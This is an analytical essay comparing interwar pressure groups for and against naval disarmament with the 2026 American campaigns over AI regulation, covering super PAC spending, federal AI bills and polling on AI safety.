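Fanning rejects the older view among scholars of international relations that public opinion hardly affects foreign policy. Even so, he ranks pressure groups below two other causes of disarmament, the memory of the First World War and the wish to save money. How much a group could achieve depended, in his view, on the political system it faced:

- In the United States, Congress was independent, parties were weak and committees argued about policy in public. Groups had the most influence there.
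- In Britain, groups could reach politicians and newspapers easily, but a government with a disciplined majority could ignore them.
- In Japan, peace groups had little access to a small circle of decision-makers, and they also faced censorship.

Even American groups won only part of what they wanted. Fanning explains that their coalitions kept shifting and that leaders often weakened their demands before adopting them. The groups did best when events such as the failure at Geneva or Hoover's election in 1928 gave them an opening.

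The cruiser bill supports him. The cut from 71 ships to 16 is the clearest success of any campaign in the table. A congressional committee made that cut, and it had to hold hearings and consider the letters it received, whereas a British government could have decided on a similar program in cabinet.

The theory explains less well why the big-navy side lost in 1932 and won in 1934. Congress was equally open in both years. An open system gives both sides access, so openness cannot explain which one prevails.

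Fanning also seems to misjudge the Japanese navy league. In his conclusion, he calls it the most important of the three leagues and credits it with almost official authority by 1930. But the league was still small then, and it grew only after the navy began to direct and finance it. The Japanese system shut out peace societies but gave admirals easy access, so in 1930 the admirals could press the cabinet without a league's help.

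Fanning finds that peace workers argued for disarmament in general and rarely asked their governments to change a technical position, partly because few of them understood the details. The navy leagues could get technical help from officers, which probably put the peace groups at a disadvantage over treaty terms. Technical knowledge mattered less in early 1928, when the peace groups only had to persuade Congress that 71 ships were too many.

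### Pressure in the background

The evidence for Britain is thinner. *Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* finds no specific decision on disarmament that either service league directly influenced, but argues that they supplied what the historian Andrew Webster calls a "background of political pressure".

The claim that the campaigns changed policy is hard to test because it fits almost any outcome. If ministers built more ships, the pressure can be said to have worked, and if they did not, it can be dismissed as background. An episode from June 1934 gives the claim some support. Neville Chamberlain, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, proposed large cuts to the army and navy budgets to pay for more aircraft, and Stanley Baldwin warned the cabinet how the Navy League might respond in Parliament and around the country. He was speaking privately and had no need to flatter the league, so he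 probably meant it. But the warning shows only that he saw the league's reaction as a drawback of the plan, not that the league saved any ships. It also concerned a budget rather than a treaty.

The Air League may have helped the Air Ministry in a similar way. In late 1932 some ministers and Foreign Office officials wanted to abolish aerial bombing, and the league's memorandum to MPs gave the ministry some public opinion to cite against them. Noel-Baker wrote in 1979 that such campaigns had created "the illusion of public support" for militarist ministers. A small society could plausibly have mattered in this way, because a minister who already agreed with it could cite it in arguments with colleagues.

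*Organised Militarism in Interwar Britain* suggests in its conclusion that the number of groups opposing the leagues is also partly a measure of the leagues' influence. This is weaker evidence, because the LNU had good reasons to answer the Navy League even if ministers ignored it. The two societies competed for the same schools and lecture halls.

### Why might a smaller side win?

The economist Mancur Olson offered the best-known answer in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Everyone enjoys a benefit such as peace or lower taxes, whether or not they helped to obtain it, so most people have a reason to leave the work to others. A few firms that each expect a large gain will find a campaign worth paying for themselves. Small groups with concentrated interests can therefore organize more easily than large groups whose members each have a little at stake.

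The American shipbuilders paid William Shearer less than a tenth of one per cent of what they feared losing from limits on cruisers, so hiring him made sense even if he had very little chance of success.

Reserve officers are another example. An essay in the Virginia Quarterly Review, apparently written in late 1928 or early 1929, describes how Coolidge's budget office economized on the army and navy for years without much public protest. The law forbade officials to ask for more money once the president had announced his budget, so regular officers had to keep quiet. Then the office cut the number of reservists who could attend summer training. These men went to luncheon clubs and knew their congressmen, and they took their complaint to Washington. The writer, who sympathized with them, thought their complaint exposed the wider neglect of the forces.

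Most of the navy leagues' members had no such private stake. National defence benefits everyone, just as peace does, so Olson's theory predicts that the leagues would also struggle for money. The British one did. The LNU had far more paying members than a simple version of the theory would predict. Olson argued that many large organizations lobby as a by-product, because people join them for other reasons. That describes the American Legion and the Daughters of the American Revolution, as well as the churches that campaigned for disarmament.

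The larger difficulty is that Olson explains who organizes but not who wins. Shearer had little effect on the Geneva talks. In 1930 the treaty's opponents lost in all three countries. Andrade notes that the nine senators who voted against the London Treaty were generally the leading supporters of a bigger navy, and the Senate also overwhelmingly rejected Walsh's attempt to declare that the country would build up to the limits. A small group clearly prevailed at Geneva, where naval advisers dominated the early talks, and in Japan in 1934. Both groups were largely made up of officers who already had a part in the decision. The state paid their salaries and gave them information, so they did not need donors.

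In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg argued that a countermovement is likely to appear when a movement shows signs of success, when its goals threaten somebody's interests, and when the opponents can find political allies. Each side's activity then helps sustain the other's, and a side that loses in one place often takes its case to another.

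American events follow this pattern closely. The navy set up its publicity section the same month Hughes signed the Washington Treaty, and the women's patriotic societies answered Carrie Chapman Catt's peace conference with one of their own. After the big-navy side suffered a setback on the cruiser bill in a House committee, William Gardiner took its case to the Senate. The peace side also shifted its efforts in 1934, when it had little success against the Vinson bill but did much better with the Senate inquiry into arms makers.

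Britain fits the theory less neatly. The prospect of a naval conference in 1921 initially won over the Navy League's own leaders, and the counter-mobilization began as a revolt inside the league. The league recovered when leading Conservatives joined its Singapore campaign in 1924. The theory is also hard to apply to Japan's admirals, who were part of the government they were campaigning against.

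### Who gained from failure?

When talks failed or a rival built more ships, the big-navy side gained an argument that ordinary voters could understand. The failed Geneva talks provided one for the cruiser bill, and foreign building provided another in 1933. According to Andrade, Japan announced a new program in January 1933, and Vinson's supporters later pointed to Japan's strength. Roosevelt's public works ships followed in June. In July Japan, spurred by the American program, authorized another carrier, another light cruiser and seven more destroyers, so each country's big-navy side could now cite the other's ships.

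A successful treaty helped the peace groups much less, because it gave them a victory to defend but removed their simplest demand. After the London treaty, the American diplomat Hugh Gibson thought his country had little interest in the coming World Disarmament Conference, because treaties already limited its navy and its army was tiny. The American delegation went to Geneva in 1932 with no plans for a naval initiative.

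Treaty limits also gave supporters of shipbuilding a respectable level to build up to. Senator Henrik Shipstead of Minnesota, who had opposed the London Treaty and also opposed the Vinson bill, said in 1934 that anyone who had voted for the treaty should, to be consistent, vote for the bill, which carried out its terms. This was hard for peace groups to answer, since they had praised the treaty as a fair settlement and now had to explain why the United States should stay below its limits.

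This asymmetry had exceptions. Fanning attributes much of the support for the Kellogg–Briand Pact to alarm over Geneva, so a failed conference could help the peace side too. Treaties did not always help the navy leagues either. Some New Zealand members left after Washington because they thought the danger had passed. Peace groups also had other demands after 1930, including limits on armies and bombers, and millions of people signed petitions to the World Disarmament Conference. Fanning gives other reasons for their decline: a generation that did not remember the war was growing up, the Depression took people's attention, and the League of Nations failed to stop aggression in Manchuria and Ethiopia. These probably mattered more than the lack of a new naval demand.

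The *Virginia Quarterly Review* essay offers another explanation of the American pattern. It argues that the peace groups brought the big-navy campaign on themselves by helping to keep the fleet below treaty strength, and that a steady building program would have taken the issue out of politics. The argument has some merit, because Congress kept delaying ships and then authorizing many at once, which alarmed other countries. But peace groups did not set Coolidge's budgets, and the essay itself says he cut the forces because economy was his main policy. Steady building would also have weakened the American case for lower limits.

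### What would prove that a campaign caused a decision?

Strong proof that a campaign changed policy would need a record of what the decision-makers wanted before the campaign and of a change after it. It would also need a private document from the time connecting the two, because politicians and lobbyists both have reasons to mislead the public. Finally, it would need a comparison showing that the other causes would not have been enough, as the failures of 1932 do for Roosevelt's part in the Vinson–Trammell Act.

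None of the eight decisions in the table has all of this evidence. The reduction of the cruiser program in February 1928 comes closest. Britten gave way during a heavy campaign and almost admitted the reason in public. But British cuts could also explain the reduction, and nobody has produced a private letter in which a committee member says that the telegrams changed his mind. In Britain, private records show that ministers considered public opinion and the Navy League, but not that either settled a question.

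The campaigns may have influenced governments without leaving evidence. A minister who expects an outcry may never put a proposal on paper. Votes can also go unrecorded. The House passed the Vinson bill by voice vote, so there is no roll call to show whether Treadway voted as the petitioners of Great Barrington had asked.

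## How does organized opposition to limits on AI compare?

The campaign against binding or agreed limits on how companies develop or release AI went through its first American general election in November 2026. It had far more money than any navy league, but it did badly. The AI industry also paid for much of the opposing campaign, and the naval disputes have no real counterpart to this.

### Who campaigns against AI restraint?

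The largest group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates). According to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), the network launched in August 2025 with about $100 million and wants light regulation under one national law that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) lists another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

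Andreessen is also one of the best-known accelerationists, writers who want AI development to go faster. In a 2023 essay, Why AI Will Save the World, he argued that AI could improve almost everything people care about and that the greatest risk was China winning the race to dominate AI.

Companies and trade associations also lobby directly. Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* lists lobbying spending for the third quarter of 2025 as $5.8 million by Meta, $1.9 million by the chipmaker Nvidia, $1.01 million by Anthropic and $920,000 by OpenAI. These totals cover all the issues the companies lobbied on, and Anthropic also lobbies for rules, so their sum would overstate spending against limits on AI. The Software & Information Industry Association responded to California's new law on advanced AI by asking Congress for a "unified, national framework".

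The campaign has also tried to show popular support. Transformer reported that an advocacy group called Build American AI was promoting a list of more than 500,000 supporters and had spent at least half a million dollars on advertisements to collect it. That is roughly a dollar a name, which makes the list about as weak a measure of public opinion as the one-yen memberships of the Japanese navy league.

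### Who campaigns for it?

Leading the Future's main opponent is Public First, another network with one arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, Public First Action. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers gave to the network's super PACs. Public First supports binding rules for the companies that build the most advanced models.

Gage distinguishes these donors from a more populist group, which objects mainly to who controls AI. Guardrails Alliance has money from AI-industry employees and from unions of teachers and professors. Tomorrow Together has leaders from Democratic politics. Both hope to make AI money a liability for any candidate who takes it.

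Other organizations lobby Congress. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and many allies, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders. They wanted the government to set mandatory safety standards, independent auditors to check the companies, and states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. The coalition resembles the one Frederick Libby ran for American peace groups in the 1920s in that most of its members exist for some other purpose.

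### What did the money buy?

By Gage's count, AI super PACs spent $72.3 million on the election. The industry's side spent $27.9 million, and the groups that favour safety rules or want to curb the companies spent $44.4 million. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that puts the total at $79 million across 68 seats in Congress.

| Network | Largest reported gifts | Competitive general-election races |
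|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $25 million each from Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina |
| Public First | $40 million from Anthropic | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | — | Every candidate they opposed lost |

Donors gave much more than the super PACs spent. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies and their leaders to the two camps combined. Some of it is unspent, including more than $20 million at Leading the Future, and some is hard to trace. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) tracked the spending for The Intercept. According to a summary of that investigation, Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the network had sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware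 corporations. A watchdog group alleges that this breaks disclosure rules.

The results in the table are weak evidence of the money's effect. Democrats gained more than forty House seats, and most of the Republicans whom either camp supported lost. Gage warns that the populist groups' record is hard to separate from this wave. She credits them with eleven wins out of eleven, but that counts the defeat of Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice, because both groups opposed him. Hashim (2026) writes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the safety groups "won big", which seems generous because most of the Republicans Public First supported lost.

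The primary for New York's 12th district is a better test, since only Democrats took part. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated Bores but not his policy. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI". Similarly, the patriotic societies' blacklists left Jane Addams with more invitations to speak than she could accept.

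In the general election, Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. The cryptocurrency industry, which Campaign Legal Center describes as the AI donors' model, does much the same. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the main crypto super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. She thinks much of such groups' power in Congress comes from legislators' fear of them. If so, a bad election could weaken Leading the Future not only through the seats it lost but also by making legislators fear it less. Stanley Baldwin's 1934 warning to his cabinet about the Navy League also concerned what the league might do.

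### The bills in Congress

Before the election, opponents of limits on AI mostly needed delay, and they got it in Washington. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* describes a year in which they disrupted executive orders, tried to override state laws and stalled a federal framework. In mid-September 2026, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the bills had reached the House floor.

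Opponents of limits on AI did much worse when they tried to stop the states from regulating it. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, recalls that in 2025 Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI laws into a budget bill. The House passed it, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. An attempt to attach the ban to a defence bill also failed, and the White House then ordered the Justice Department to challenge the states' laws. California, New York and Illinois passed laws on advanced AI anyway, and the Illinois law requires annual independent safety audits.

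*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main federal bills on 4 December. Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, sponsors one of them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test models | Power over dangerous models |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent evaluators | Government could order corrections or a pause |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Independent evaluators | No release without approval |
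| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary could block a release |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The SAFE AI Act is the only one with a Republican sponsor, Maloy. It is also the only one that would let the government limit how fast the capabilities of companies' models grow. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. Irwin (2026) reported in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that Senator Bernie Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar went further in September with a bill to ban superintelligence.

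Hashim expects a bill stronger than the original FRONTIER Act to pass early in 2027. He wrote this the morning after the election, when Democrats looked likely to hold 56 Senate seats and so need four Republican votes to overcome a filibuster. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. The administration's position is more complicated than it sounds in speeches, since Hashim and his colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current practice into law.

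### Industry money

The shipbuilders who secretly hired William Shearer and the investors behind Leading the Future had much the same motive, since a limit might cost them far more than a campaign against it. Their campaigns differ in scale, however. The Navy League of the United States raised about $30,000 a year in 1931, roughly $650,000 in today's money, and Leading the Future started with about 150 times as much after adjusting for inflation.

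The navy leagues had smaller budgets than the AI super PACs, and they spent them arguing for ships. William Gardiner's pamphlets were often wrong, but they made clear what the Navy League wanted and why. AI super PACs often advertise about subjects other than AI. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online advertising campaigns. One ad praised a Utah Democrat because he had "fought back against MAGA", while another promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". Such ads are a sensible way to help a candidate, but they do nothing to persuade anyone that AI needs fewer rules.

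Funding is also disclosed differently now. The public learned of Shearer's fees only when he sued for more. American law now requires super PACs to name their donors, so voters could learn within months who had paid for Leading the Future. The main uncertainty is where some of the money went afterwards. Nonprofit groups, which both camps use, can often avoid naming their donors.

### Experts on the inside

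The most effective opponents of naval limits were officers the state employed as its experts on ships. When Admiral Beatty told the British cabinet that the navy needed seventy cruisers, ministers could question his reasoning but had no other staff to produce a rival figure. Congress is in a similar position with AI. The September letter to the Senate complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the companies' models could do. The people who know most about the models work for the companies, which helps explain why all three bills focus so heavily on who tests the models and from where.

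The AI experts are divided, though, in a way that most naval staffs were not. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) notes that even leaders of the companies developing the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. Employees of AI companies gave money to Guardrails Alliance and to Dream NYC, an ally of Public First. Admiral Pratt supported both naval treaties, but few of his colleagues would.

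Advocates of AI restraint have access to technical expertise that the peace movement badly lacked. Peace workers rarely challenged the admirals' technical claims, partly because few of them could, while AI safety groups can call on people who have built the systems in question.

An executive's call for a general slowdown commits the company to nothing until its rivals also have to stop. Disarmament by agreement had the same attraction in the 1930s. It was a reasonable position, but also an easy one to hold.

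### The foreign rival

Opponents of limits on AI now point to China as the American Navy League pointed to Britain in 1928. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes the Trump administration as focused on winning the AI race, particularly against China, by removing obstacles such as burdensome regulation. Trump has also resisted calls to slow development because he fears that China would gain an advantage.

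Trahan says events have "debunked" the China argument, because California's law has been in force since January 2026 and many of the world's top AI companies are still there. This is evidence against the claim that any rule at all would drive companies away. It does not settle whether a pause or a licensing system would let China catch up, because California's law imposes neither and has been in force for only eleven months.

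On this point, opponents of AI restraint have a stronger case than the navy leagues did. The naval treaties limited rivals too, whereas all three bills in Congress are domestic laws that would require nothing of China. The bills are closer to the cuts Britain made alone, which the British Navy League found much easier to attack than the Washington Treaty. How much this matters depends on the rule. An audit that takes a few weeks would barely reduce an American company's lead, but a legal limit on how fast its models improve could reduce it a great deal unless China accepted one too.

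The argument about competition with China seems to move officials more than voters. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, slightly less than half of adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to prioritize competing with China, while about eight in ten said this about keeping AI under human control. Big-navy campaigners were most successful with voters and Congress after events abroad, such as the breakdown of the Geneva conference. A Chinese model that clearly overtook the American ones might similarly increase support for the opponents of limits on AI.

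### Loyalty and good faith

American patriotic societies accused the peace movement of serving Moscow, while the most prominent attacks on AI safety advocates have been about money and motives. In his 2023 essay, Andreessen compared supporters of AI regulation to the Baptists who backed Prohibition from conviction and the bootleggers who backed it for profit. In October 2025 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that suited it.

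In its defence, which Transformer quoted that month, Anthropic said it was committed to "American AI leadership" and agreed with the administration on key areas of policy. The League of Nations Union had answered its critics in a similar way, spending years explaining that it did not want Britain to disarm alone. Both organizations had to prove their patriotism before they could discuss their proposals.

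Sacks's charge has a stronger basis than the patriotic societies' spider web chart did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how the government regulates its competitors, and it is fair to ask whether its proposals serve that interest. But people who use the charge to dismiss the safety argument without answering it are being unfair, because a proposal can be both profitable and good.

Supporters of limits on AI question their opponents' motives just as freely. Guardrails Alliance says it aims to make AI money "politically toxic", much as Philip Noel-Baker tried to discredit the Air League through its donors.

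### What do voters want?

In a national poll of 2,140 American adults taken from 24 to 28 September 2026, 64 per cent thought AI technology in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About a quarter thought the pace was right, and only 8 per cent thought it was too slow. The poll's margin of error was 2.9 points.

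Other autumn polls had similar results. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half the voters in a September survey said AI was moving too fast. In October, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of US voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

The September national poll also asked how important several aims should be for the government. About eight in ten adults rated human control extremely or very important, and about half said the same of promoting innovation, so at least about three in ten rated both that highly. Many voters in the British Peace Ballot likewise supported both arms limits and armed force.

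A poll question that makes people choose between safety and innovation hides this overlap. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" Safety got 76 per cent and innovation 12 per cent. Even among Republicans, 73 per cent chose safety and 18 per cent innovation. Most respondents put safety first, but they would not necessarily give up innovation to get it.

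None of these questions included a particular law or its cost, and neither did the Peace Ballot's question about an all-round reduction of armaments, so the answers have the same weakness. Campaigners can use the answers about AI to show that voters want something done, but not that voters want model licensing.

Hashim thinks AI decided few votes in November outside local races and ballot measures, and he is probably right. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor, but the poll combined two subjects, and voters can consider a factor major even if it doesn't change their choice. Neither party has a clear advantage on the issue yet. When asked which party would handle AI better, 23 per cent of adults chose the Democrats, 21 per cent chose the Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither.

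### Who would save money?

Taxpayers paid for warships, so even people who cared nothing for the peace movement had a reason to support naval limits. Advocates of AI restraint have no such allies, because private investors finance most AI development. According to Transformer, Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round in May 2026. A pause in training new models would save the government very little and might cost it tax revenue.

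The closest counterparts to the old economizers may be people who live near data centers, the large buildings that house the computers AI needs. Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November. Some measures dealt directly with public money. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a report that voters in Perry, Ohio, put conditions on large computing companies seeking tax breaks. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short-term moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in US data center capacity. Such moratoria might slow AI more than any bill now in Congress, although many of the people who voted for them were probably thinking about their own town, much as most American businessmen who supported the Washington Treaty were thinking about their taxes.

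The two cases also differ on jobs. A shipyard closure gave congressmen a reason to vote for cruisers, and in 1934 Roosevelt could present warships as work for the unemployed. AI companies have a much harder time making that argument, and fear of unemployment now gives congressmen a reason to vote for limits. About eight in ten adults said in the September poll that protecting American workers should be a high priority, and Ortutay and Sanders quote a Minnesota truck driver who expects self-driving trucks to take his job.

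### Builders who ask for rules

In the 1930s the Nye Committee found no record of a munitions company helping any proposal to limit arms. AI companies, by contrast, sometimes demand rules for the technology they build, while also lobbying over those rules. *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Bond and McDaniel, 2026) treats the midterm spending largely as a fight between rival camps inside the industry.

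Individuals are as hard to classify as companies. Brockman is among the largest donors to Leading the Future. In early December, Hashim and his colleagues reported that Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called for standards to keep people "in control of the future". Supporting both is consistent, since Leading the Future also says it wants a national law, and the disagreement is over how much that law should require.

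Anthropic shows both the value and the danger of an ally like this. Its $40 million was less than 0.1% of what it raised in that round, about the same proportion as Shearer's fees to the orders the shipbuilders feared losing. So a firm with much at stake can finance a campaign for limits as easily as one against them. But in October a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to Politico. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even create legal obstacles to stopping the release of a dangerous model. He also feared that passing it would prevent stronger laws later.

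The AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* complains that companies spent 2023 calling themselves "pro-regulation" and then proved fickle. The charge fits some firms better than others, but it identifies a problem that the peace movement never had, since no one had reason to suspect that a shipbuilder like Bethlehem Steel was writing the League of Nations Union's proposals.

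### What can be counted, and who uses it?

A battleship took years to build in a yard that foreign attachés could often watch, and the treaties measured it by tonnage and gun size. AI models are software, which a company can copy, change or run out of sight. In Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control (2022), which surveys past agreements including the interwar naval treaties, Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argue that limits succeed when states find them both desirable and feasible, and that compliance is especially hard to check for AI because so much depends on the software.

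Parts of AI development are easier to count. Data centers are large and need a great deal of electricity, and the most advanced chips come from a few suppliers. The SAFE AI Act would allow limits on the "inputs" to new models as well as on their capabilities. An input such as computing power is something like tonnage, a crude measure that inspectors could check. It would also share tonnage's main defect, because developers would try to get more from the same computing power, just as navies made the 10,000-ton cruiser as powerful as they could.

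Few people had any personal use for a cruiser, but more than a billion people use AI, and some of them might resist a limit that took away a tool they relied on. There is little sign of such a movement so far. People evidently can use AI and still think it is moving too fast, and the current bills deal mainly with future models, which nobody outside the companies has used. If a law ever withdrew a popular product, opponents of the law could recruit the product's users, and navy leagues had no comparable group to draw on.

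### The case against restraint

According to Gage's summary, the advocates argue that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the separate state laws. The naval record is relevant to only part of this argument.

The naval comparison is least useful for judging what people would lose if limits delayed AI's benefits. If AI produces better medicines and cheaper goods, delay will harm people, even if nobody can identify them. Not building a cruiser deprived no patient of treatment and usually saved taxpayers money. Anyone who cites the naval treaties in support of AI limits should acknowledge that limiting navies meant giving up less.

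The naval history gives more support to the complaint that limits protect established companies. The Washington ratios fixed the naval powers' ranking as it stood in 1922, and Japanese officers' resentment of that ranking helped destroy the treaty system. Licensing rules that only the richest AI companies could afford to follow might have a similar effect on smaller firms and on countries that started late.

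A limit can also push competition into whatever it leaves out, as the treaties' limits on battleships pushed it into cruisers. An AI law that covered only public releases would leave companies free to use their most powerful models internally, including to help develop the next ones. The proposed SAFE AI Act would require testing before internal use too, apparently to avoid this problem.

The claim about foreign rivals has mixed support. Japan kept up with its treaty allowance while the United States fell far behind, and Japan then left the treaty system. Opponents of AI restraint could fairly cite this as a warning about keeping to limits with a determined competitor. But the treaties allowed the United States to build the ships it lacked, and its own government chose not to. Japan also had to give two years' notice, which left the other powers time to build. An AI agreement might need a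 much shorter notice period to be useful, since the leader in AI can change within months.

The naval history has no parallel to the debate over whether a federal law on AI should override state ones, because only national governments ran navies. In this respect, opponents of limits on AI have a harder task than the navy leagues, each of which could concentrate on one capital. When Congress did not act on AI, California, New York and Illinois passed their own laws.
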